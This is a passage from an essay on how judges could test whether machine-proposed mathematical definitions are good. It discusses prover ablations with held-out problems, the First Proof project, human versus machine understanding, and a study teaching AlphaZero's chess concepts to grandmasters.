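The test also rejects some very good definitions, and in 1960 it would have rejected schemes. If schemes shorten each paper that uses them by ten pages, it takes a hundred papers to offset Grothendieck and Dieudonné's thousand-page treatise, and hardly any such papers existed then. A program that searched the older literature for repeated phrases would probably not have found the idea, because people had described number rings and curves in different words.

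Asvin G. gives a more basic reason not to rely on compression, which is that a score based on existing texts cannot account for questions nobody has asked yet. The zeta function gave a shorter description of what Gauss had noticed in his tables of primes, but it also led people to ask where the function is zero. That question is natural for a function of a complex variable but very awkward to state in terms of primes.

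### Payoff on problems the proposer did not choose

A definition's downstream payoff usually takes years to appear because people have to learn the definition before they can use it, but machines can try it immediately. Judges can test for payoff with an ablation, running the same prover with and without the definition, using equal compute, and comparing the results.

One example, which Asvin G. discusses, is the puzzle of using dominoes to cover the 62 squares left on a chessboard after two diagonally opposite corners are removed. A program that only tries arrangements gets almost no information from each failure. If it also has the notion of a square's colour, it can settle the question with one count. Every domino covers one square of each colour, but 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other remain, so no arrangement works.

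Colour makes an enormous difference on this board, but the puzzle may be the only one where it helps. We have to try other boards. If we remove one square of each colour instead, 31 of each remain and the count settles nothing. That is why the test needs held-out problems, which the proposer did not see or choose. A full experiment could go like this:

1. The proposer submits the definition, a few basic lemmas with proofs, and a prediction of where it will help. Nobody changes these afterwards.
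2. The judges collect held-out problems from the predicted area and from neighbouring ones. They state every problem without the new word.
3. The prover attempts each problem with the old library alone.
4. It tries again with the new lemmas added, but restated without the definition.
5. It tries again with the definition and its lemmas.
6. As a further control, it tries with a dummy definition, which abbreviates some common phrase and comes with the same number of true lemmas.

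Every attempt gets the same amount of computing, including what the prover uses to read the new material. Since provers don't give the same answer every time, the judges also have to repeat the runs.

The restated lemmas are the most important control. Suppose there are 100 problems, and the prover solves 30 with the old library, 42 with the restated lemmas and 45 with the definition. The restated lemmas account for 12 of the 15 extra problems, so the definition itself adds only 3. This may understate the definition's value, because perhaps nobody would have found those lemmas without it. The judges could check by giving another copy of the prover the definition with no lemmas, to see whether it finds useful ones.

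The problems are hard to find. The First Proof project, which Mohammed Abouzaid, Nikhil Srivastava, Rachel Ward and Lauren Williams organise, asked mathematicians for problems they had solved but not published, with proofs of at most eight pages. The contributors agreed not to discuss them with any AI system that might store the conversation. The organisers then tried the problems on several public models and dropped two, one because it followed immediately from a known result and the other because a model found a paper that nearly answered it. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest an easier method for number theory, choosing equations at random and asking for their whole-number solutions or a proof that there are none. The supply is unlimited and the proposer can't influence it, but most random equations are of no interest.

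Ten problems, as in First Proof, would be too few. Suppose the prover solves four problems with the definition that it can't solve without it, and still solves all the others it could solve before. If the definition had no effect, each of those four differences would be equally likely to go either way, so all four would favour the definition by chance one time in sixteen.

A worthless definition can pass an ablation in several ways. It can bundle many unrelated useful facts, which the restated lemmas should reveal. It can abbreviate a phrase that appears in many of the problems and so save the prover some reading, which is why the dummy should be an abbreviation too. It can also pass by luck. If one in twenty useless definitions passes this way, a proposer who submits 1,000 of them will get about 50 through. Barkeshli and colleagues' criteria for a discovery program include selecting a small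 number of its proposals and giving reasons for choosing them. Limiting the number of entries and using fresh problems each time would make luck much less of a worry.

Even with better controls, the ablation can only test a definition on today's problems, and some definitions prove useful on problems that nobody has thought of yet. In 1800 an ablation might have shown that the Legendre symbol shortens proofs of quadratic reciprocity, but it couldn't have shown anything about Artin's law. The prover may also do badly with the new vocabulary at first if it trained on millions of pages in the old one, much as Grothendieck and Dieudonné warned that knowing classical geometry could get in their readers' way. Failing an ablation is therefore weak evidence against a definition, especially an ambitious one.

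We can't test how geometers in 1960 would have done without schemes, but the Italian problem about families of curves comes close to such an ablation. Enriques could not complete his proof without schemes, and Grothendieck's theory later settled the question. The comparison isn't properly controlled, because geometers had also gained Serre's cohomology in the meantime. The result also depends heavily on which problem the judges choose. If they had chosen only Weil's Riemann hypothesis, schemes would still have been failing the test in 1973.

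### What First Proof does not measure

First Proof is the most careful public attempt to test how well AI systems do research mathematics, and it has excluded definitions from the start. The report on its first ten problems, *First Proof* (2026), lists new definitions and frameworks as part of research but covers only answering questions that mathematicians have already chosen, because that is the easiest part to measure.

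In the second report, dated 10 June 2026, Abouzaid and colleagues wrote that finding the right definitions and conjectures is at least as important as proving the conjectures, but that "At present we do not have concrete proposals for devising experiments" to measure whether AI systems can produce useful definitions. So they graded proofs again. For seven of the ten problems, referees passed at least one solution. No system got far with the metric geometry problem. The organisers planned a third batch for August to October and expected to run it in much the same way.

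Barkeshli and colleagues suggested in April that a new concept should either help solve an open problem or lead to new directions, so that people use it often. They would track human use through citations. This test would work, but slowly, and the count would have to exclude papers written by the proposer's own systems.

Gangloff's advice to keep a new definition provisionally also relies on later use. It suits an explorer program, but a judge can't use it to find out within a few weeks whether a definition is good.

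An ablation could do that, though nobody appears to have run one on a new machine-made definition. First Proof already has unpublished problems, computers it controls and about 30 expert referees. To run an ablation, it would need many more problems and a definition worth testing. The referees would also have several times as many proofs to read, unless the prover wrote them in Lean.

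## Right for whom: human understanding and machine use

An ablation can show that a definition helps a machine prove theorems, even if no person understands the definition. Asvin G. imagined a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that was 10,000 pages long and correct but contained no ideas anyone could reuse. He asked whether it would count as mathematics, and answered that this depends on what mathematics is for. Whether a definition is the right one also depends on what mathematics is for, so people who disagree about that will trust different tests.

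### Understanding, structure or tools

Fields medalist William Thurston told a discouraged student, "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." David Bessis, a former research mathematician who founded a machine-learning company, builds on this remark in *The fall of the theorem economy* (April 2026). He argues that theorems were a good measure of understanding only because people find them so hard to prove. People had to develop better concepts before they could prove a hard theorem, so whoever proved a famous conjecture had almost certainly found some. That inference fails if a machine can prove the theorem without developing such concepts.

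One of Bessis's examples is a Lean proof of Maryna Viazovska's theorems on packing spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions, which the company Math Inc produced with AI in early 2026. The proof is about 200,000 lines long and contains no clean definitions or lemmas that Mathlib could adopt. Bessis quotes Alex Kontorovich, who uses the word "canonization" for the missing work of turning a one-off formalisation into general, reusable library mathematics. This work often changes the definitions. Bessis calls unintelligible mathematics "literally meaningless", because at present only human brains can make sense of mathematics.

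Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, puts a similar step last in his list of what should happen to a problem: solve, verify, communicate, digest, accept and canonicalize. According to Duke Kunshan University's *AI × LEARNING* (2026), he told the International Congress of Mathematicians in July that this step, the slowest, is also the most valuable. The Indian Express reported that in a lecture at Caltech on 9 October, he compared open problems to lighthouses, which guide explorers but aren't their destination. He argued that failed attempts can be worth more than the solution, and that machines that reach the solution too quickly may cut off other ideas.

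On this view, a definition that nobody can absorb is not yet right, but it is hard to say what "not yet" means here. Krull's audience laughed at his prime ideals, and some twenty years later geometers built their subject on them. Either the definition became right when people got used to it, or it was right all along and they needed time. The second answer seems more natural, but it means that something other than people's ability to absorb the definition made it right.

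Barkeshli and colleagues consider what that might be. They picture all the provable statements of a formal system as one enormous network, whose links show which statements follow from which. Human mathematics is a tiny part of it. Perhaps some feature of the network marks out the important parts, whoever is looking. One candidate is the efficiency of a theorem,

E = (length of its shortest proof) / (length of its statement).

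A theorem scores highly if it is short to state but takes a lot of work to prove, since quoting it saves that work. Definitions matter because they shorten both statements and proofs. The formula doesn't depend on anyone's taste, so in principle a judge could use it without considering human understanding.

In practice, no program can find the shortest proof of every theorem. Proof lengths also depend on the formal system, and translating a proof from one system to another can make it enormously longer. Barkeshli and colleagues present this picture without committing to it. They also describe a rival one, in which mathematics is a collection of tools that people invented, and they compare the history of mathematics to evolution, where natural laws set limits but chance also plays a part. They suggest that if the network has no special features, a machine might need to understand people, and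 even experience the physical world, before it could do mathematics that people care about.

Asvin G. takes the idea of tools further. For him a concept is anything that reshapes a search, and a good one increases the information gained for each unit of effort. But effort depends on who is searching. One of his examples is testing whether a number is divisible by 3 by adding its digits. The digits of 1,234,567 add up to 28, which is not divisible by 3, so the number isn't either. The test saves a person a long division, but a computer has little use for it because it can simply divide. The test also depends on writing numbers in base ten. Divisibility by 3 itself has neither limitation. To know whether a machine's definition is good for everyone, a judge would have to separate concepts like the test from concepts like divisibility. That is easy here but may be very hard in new mathematics.

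The four colour theorem shows how a reasoner's limits affect which concepts it looks for. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced the problem of colouring every map with four colours to 1,482 configurations, which took a computer over a thousand hours to check. Mathematicians accepted the proof grudgingly, because nobody could check its main step by hand. A later team reduced the number to 633, still far too many. A reasoner that could check 1,482 cases as easily as people check four would have much less reason to want a better concept.

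### Would independent systems find the same concepts?

Even a very fast machine needs concepts. Barkeshli and colleagues estimate that the time to find a proof grows roughly like bᵐ, where m is the length of the shortest proof and b measures how many choices the searcher faces at each step. If b is 2, a machine a million times faster than a person can find proofs only about 20 steps longer in the same time, since 2²⁰ is about a million. To go much further, it needs good abstractions that make the proofs shorter.

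A machine that needs abstractions doesn't necessarily need the same ones as people. Asvin G. expects machines to accept more computation and fewer concepts. Barkeshli and colleagues imagine a superhuman mathematician who is satisfied with a two-page explanation of Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Such a reader would either fill in huge gaps unaided or use much denser concepts than ours. So even people who expect machine concepts to differ from human ones can't say how they would differ.

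The best evidence on this question comes from chess. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned by playing against itself and never saw a human game. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues (2022) accurately predicted the values of many of the human chess concepts they tested from the activity inside its neural network, although nothing in the training rewarded AlphaZero for playing like a human.

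This is limited evidence for a common structure. The researchers looked mainly for concepts that people already had, and predicting a concept from the network doesn't prove that AlphaZero uses it. People and AlphaZero also played the same game by the same rules, whereas in mathematics a reasoner partly chooses which questions to study, and different questions may lead to different concepts.

Bessis invented "divided Garside categories" while working on what became his solution of a classical conjecture about reflection groups, and thought they were his most original idea. He then discovered that they were essentially equivalent to a construction from algebraic K-theory, a different branch of mathematics. The coincidence suggests that the notion is natural, although everyone involved was a human mathematician with a similar education.

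Language models can't easily settle the matter, because they learn from texts that already contain human concepts. Barkeshli and colleagues instead imagine two groups of mathematicians who can't communicate with each other but can each consult an oracle that answers very hard questions. They ask whether the two groups' mathematics would stay similar or diverge.

Researchers could try a modest version with machines by starting several systems from the same axioms, without human texts, and giving some more memory and others more speed. If all the systems kept much the same definitions, that would support the idea of a common structure. If the definitions varied with memory and speed, Asvin G. would be right that they are fitted to the reasoner, and a judge would have to ask for whom a definition works.

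### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

If machines find concepts that people lack, it matters a great deal whether people can learn them. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tested this with four chess grandmasters, all current or former world champions, in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025).

The researchers first had to find concepts inside AlphaZero. For a given position, they took the line of play that AlphaZero preferred and a worse line that it had considered. At step t, the network's activity is a list of numbers, zₜ⁺ for the better line and zₜ⁻ for the worse one. They then looked for a list of weights v that

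makes ‖v‖₁ as small as possible, subject to v·zₜ⁺ ≥ v·zₜ⁻ at every step t.

Here ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights, and keeping it small makes most of them zero. So v selects a few features of the network's activity that are at least as strong throughout the better line as in the worse one. For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed. Other positions in which the same v separates good play from bad serve as examples of the concept.

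Most of these candidate concepts were no use for teaching. To test them, the researchers took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20 per cent of a concept's examples. They trained it on some of the examples and tested it on others, and it learned more from them than from random positions. The requirements for this test eliminated 97.6 per cent of the concepts. The researchers discarded 27.1 per cent of the rest because patterns from human games described them too well, so fewer than 20 out of 1,000 candidates would survive both steps.

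Each grandmaster studied three or four of the surviving concepts. They solved four puzzles for each concept, saw AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which concept each puzzle belonged to. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
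| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

The share of correct answers rose from 25 to 47 per cent. Results improved for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and got worse for 2.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good central square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated to the same square. The pawn move weakened Black's king, which later let White give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better. Without that pawn move, White would be losing. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of the four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

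Schut and colleagues call their study a proof of concept, and it has serious weaknesses. It included a control for the earlier version of AlphaZero, training on random positions, but no control for the grandmasters. The grandmasters may just have learned to look for strange moves, as the researchers acknowledge. The researchers report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. But with 8 concepts up, 3 unchanged and 2 down, the standard error can't be much below 0.3 if each concept counts as one observation, so the gain is less certain than reported.

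The pupils were also among the best players in the world, and they saw only concepts that had passed the tests on machines. So the result makes it plausible that people can learn *some* machine concepts, but it doesn't show how many.

Schut and colleagues had difficulty saying what the examples of a chess concept had in common. The grandmasters seem to have learned what Asvin G. calls an implicit concept, one that changes which of the available moves a player considers. A mathematical definition is explicit, already stated in words or code, so pupils can work out its consequences for themselves. But Asvin G. thinks people become fluent in a concept mainly through examples, even in abstract mathematics, so a machine's definition should come with a course of exercises.

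It is hard to check whether a definition is the right one because there is no answer key. In chess, AlphaZero's move is a reasonable key because AlphaZero plays better than any person, and anyone who doubts the move can play the position out. Students could learn a useless definition quickly and get every exercise right, so their success would not show that the definition is the right one.

### What a weaker judge can do

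A judge who can't match the proposer can still ask for things that are hard to produce but easy to check.

One test is whether the new notion recovers known theory. If a machine proposes a new kind of dimension for a large class of spaces, the judge can require that a line have dimension 1 and a plane dimension 2, and can ask for proofs of some standard theorems about dimension. But a definition that gives familiar spaces their usual dimension and all others dimension 17 would meet these demands. The judge should therefore also require a single argument that covers familiar and unfamiliar spaces together. Even then, the test checks only the cases where the old and new notions overlap. Gauss and Kummer's definition of an integer in a larger number system worked in the cases they studied but failed elsewhere.

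The judge can also ask for small worked examples, preferably ones the judge chooses. Euler's solution to the Königsberg bridge problem, which Asvin G. discusses, is a good model. The city had seven bridges joining four areas of land, and people wanted a walk that crossed each bridge exactly once. Euler counted the bridges at each area, a number now called its degree. A walker who enters an area has to leave it, except at the start and end of the walk, so at most two areas can have odd degree. All four areas had odd degree (5, 3, 3 and 3), so no such walk exists.

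Removing one bridge between the area of degree 5 and a neighbour joined to it by two bridges changes the degrees to 4, 2, 3 and 3. Euler's concept no longer rules out a walk that crosses every bridge exactly once, and it predicts that any such walk must start at one of the two areas of odd degree and end at the other. A judge who knows no graph theory can draw the map and find such a walk in a minute.

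Some good concepts have no small examples that show why they are useful. The smallest perfectoid spaces are easy to describe only to someone who already knows a lot of algebra. Small examples can also mislead. For example, manifolds of up to three dimensions don't show that the topological and smooth notions differ.

A second system could also argue for a rival definition. It could look for an object that the first definition wrongly includes, a simpler definition that gives the same theorems, or a proof that nothing satisfies the first one. This helps because a judge may be able to check an objection without being able to find it.

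The judge may side with the more persuasive advocate, even if its definition is worse. To reduce this risk, the judge could count only arguments that end in a calculation or a Lean proof. But some disputes, like the one over the copies in Mochizuki's theory, don't reduce to such small checks. Two systems that learned from the same texts may also miss the same flaw. If the rival definition is better for one purpose and worse for another, as with "prime" and "irreducible", the judge should keep both.

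Students can test a definition by trying to use it. An experiment could improve on the grandmaster study by randomly assigning students either to learn the machine's definition, with examples, or to spend the same number of hours on the best existing approach. Both groups would then attempt held-out problems without AI. If the effect were as large as the rise from 25 to 47 per cent, the experiment would need roughly 75 independent answers in each group to have a good chance of detecting it. Answers from the same student aren't independent, so a single small seminar would not be enough.

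This test would measure the quality of the teaching as well as the definition. It would also favour ideas that people can learn in a few weeks, and schemes would probably have failed it in 1960. How much a failure matters depends on one's view of mathematics. For Bessis it would be a serious problem, since mathematics is supposed to benefit people. For Asvin G. the same definition might still be an excellent tool for machines. Someone who believes in a common structure would want to know whether other machines had also found the definition.

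A community can adopt a definition provisionally. Any use of a defined term can be replaced with the body of its definition, so a library's maintainers can mark a new definition as experimental, see who uses it, and later replace it with its body if nobody does. Barkeshli and colleagues describe how to make such changes easier by having later work refer to named properties of an object rather than the details of its construction. Strickland's definition of a localisation in Lean worked this way. Clausen and Scholze recently revised a definition after mathematicians had tried it out, moving to light condensed sets.

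But early use predicts later use, as Gangloff found in Mathlib, so a mediocre definition that is added early could collect uses and look better than it is. Machines could also submit far more provisional definitions than anyone can review. Tao says mathematics is moving from a scarcity of proofs to an abundance, and Duke Kunshan University reports that a website for Paul Erdős's problems already has dozens of AI proofs that nobody has vouched for. As with ablations, the judge would have to limit the number of submissions.

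### Hairer's remark and what followed

So far, judges have had very few machine-made concepts to practise on. In February 2026 Martin Hairer, a Fields medallist and one of the mathematicians behind First Proof, said that he had seen no plausible example of a language model producing "a genuinely new idea and/or concept" (The Indian Express, *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test*, 2026). He made the remark to a high-school student who worried that AI would make mathematicians useless, and used it to argue that mathematics was "quite 'safe'".

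The evidence from the next two months mostly supported Hairer's view. According to Bessis, the mathematician Daniel Litt examined the AI solutions to the first ten First Proof problems and noticed that human authors often invent useful objects and terms as they write, while the models "usually just plow ahead". In April, Barkeshli and colleagues wrote that there was no generally accepted case of an AI making a mathematical discovery on its own, except in narrow areas where a computer searches a space that people have set up. AlphaZero's chess concepts don't contradict Hairer's view either, since AlphaZero is not a language model and never stated them.

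Machines then solved much harder problems, but that doesn't by itself mean they had new concepts. Bessis expects large gains from what he calls the "Overhang", the results mathematicians could reach by connecting ideas already in the literature. Tao made a similar point in July, attributing AI's success to the mature theories and textbooks it can draw on (quoted in Simons Foundation, *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math*, 2026). OpenAI's October manuscripts, in which Xie found no new foundational theory, fit this description fairly well.

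The theta tower is the strongest evidence against Hairer's February remark. Its ingredients were mostly known, and Alpöge worked on it with Claude. But it is a plausible example of a new *idea* that a language model helped to produce, so the remark needs qualification.

The part about *concepts* had held up better by early December 2026. The tower still had no theory of its own then, but only a few weeks had passed.

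The shortage of machine-made concepts may also reflect what people ask machines to do. First Proof grades only answers, so a system that invented a good concept along the way would get no extra credit for it.
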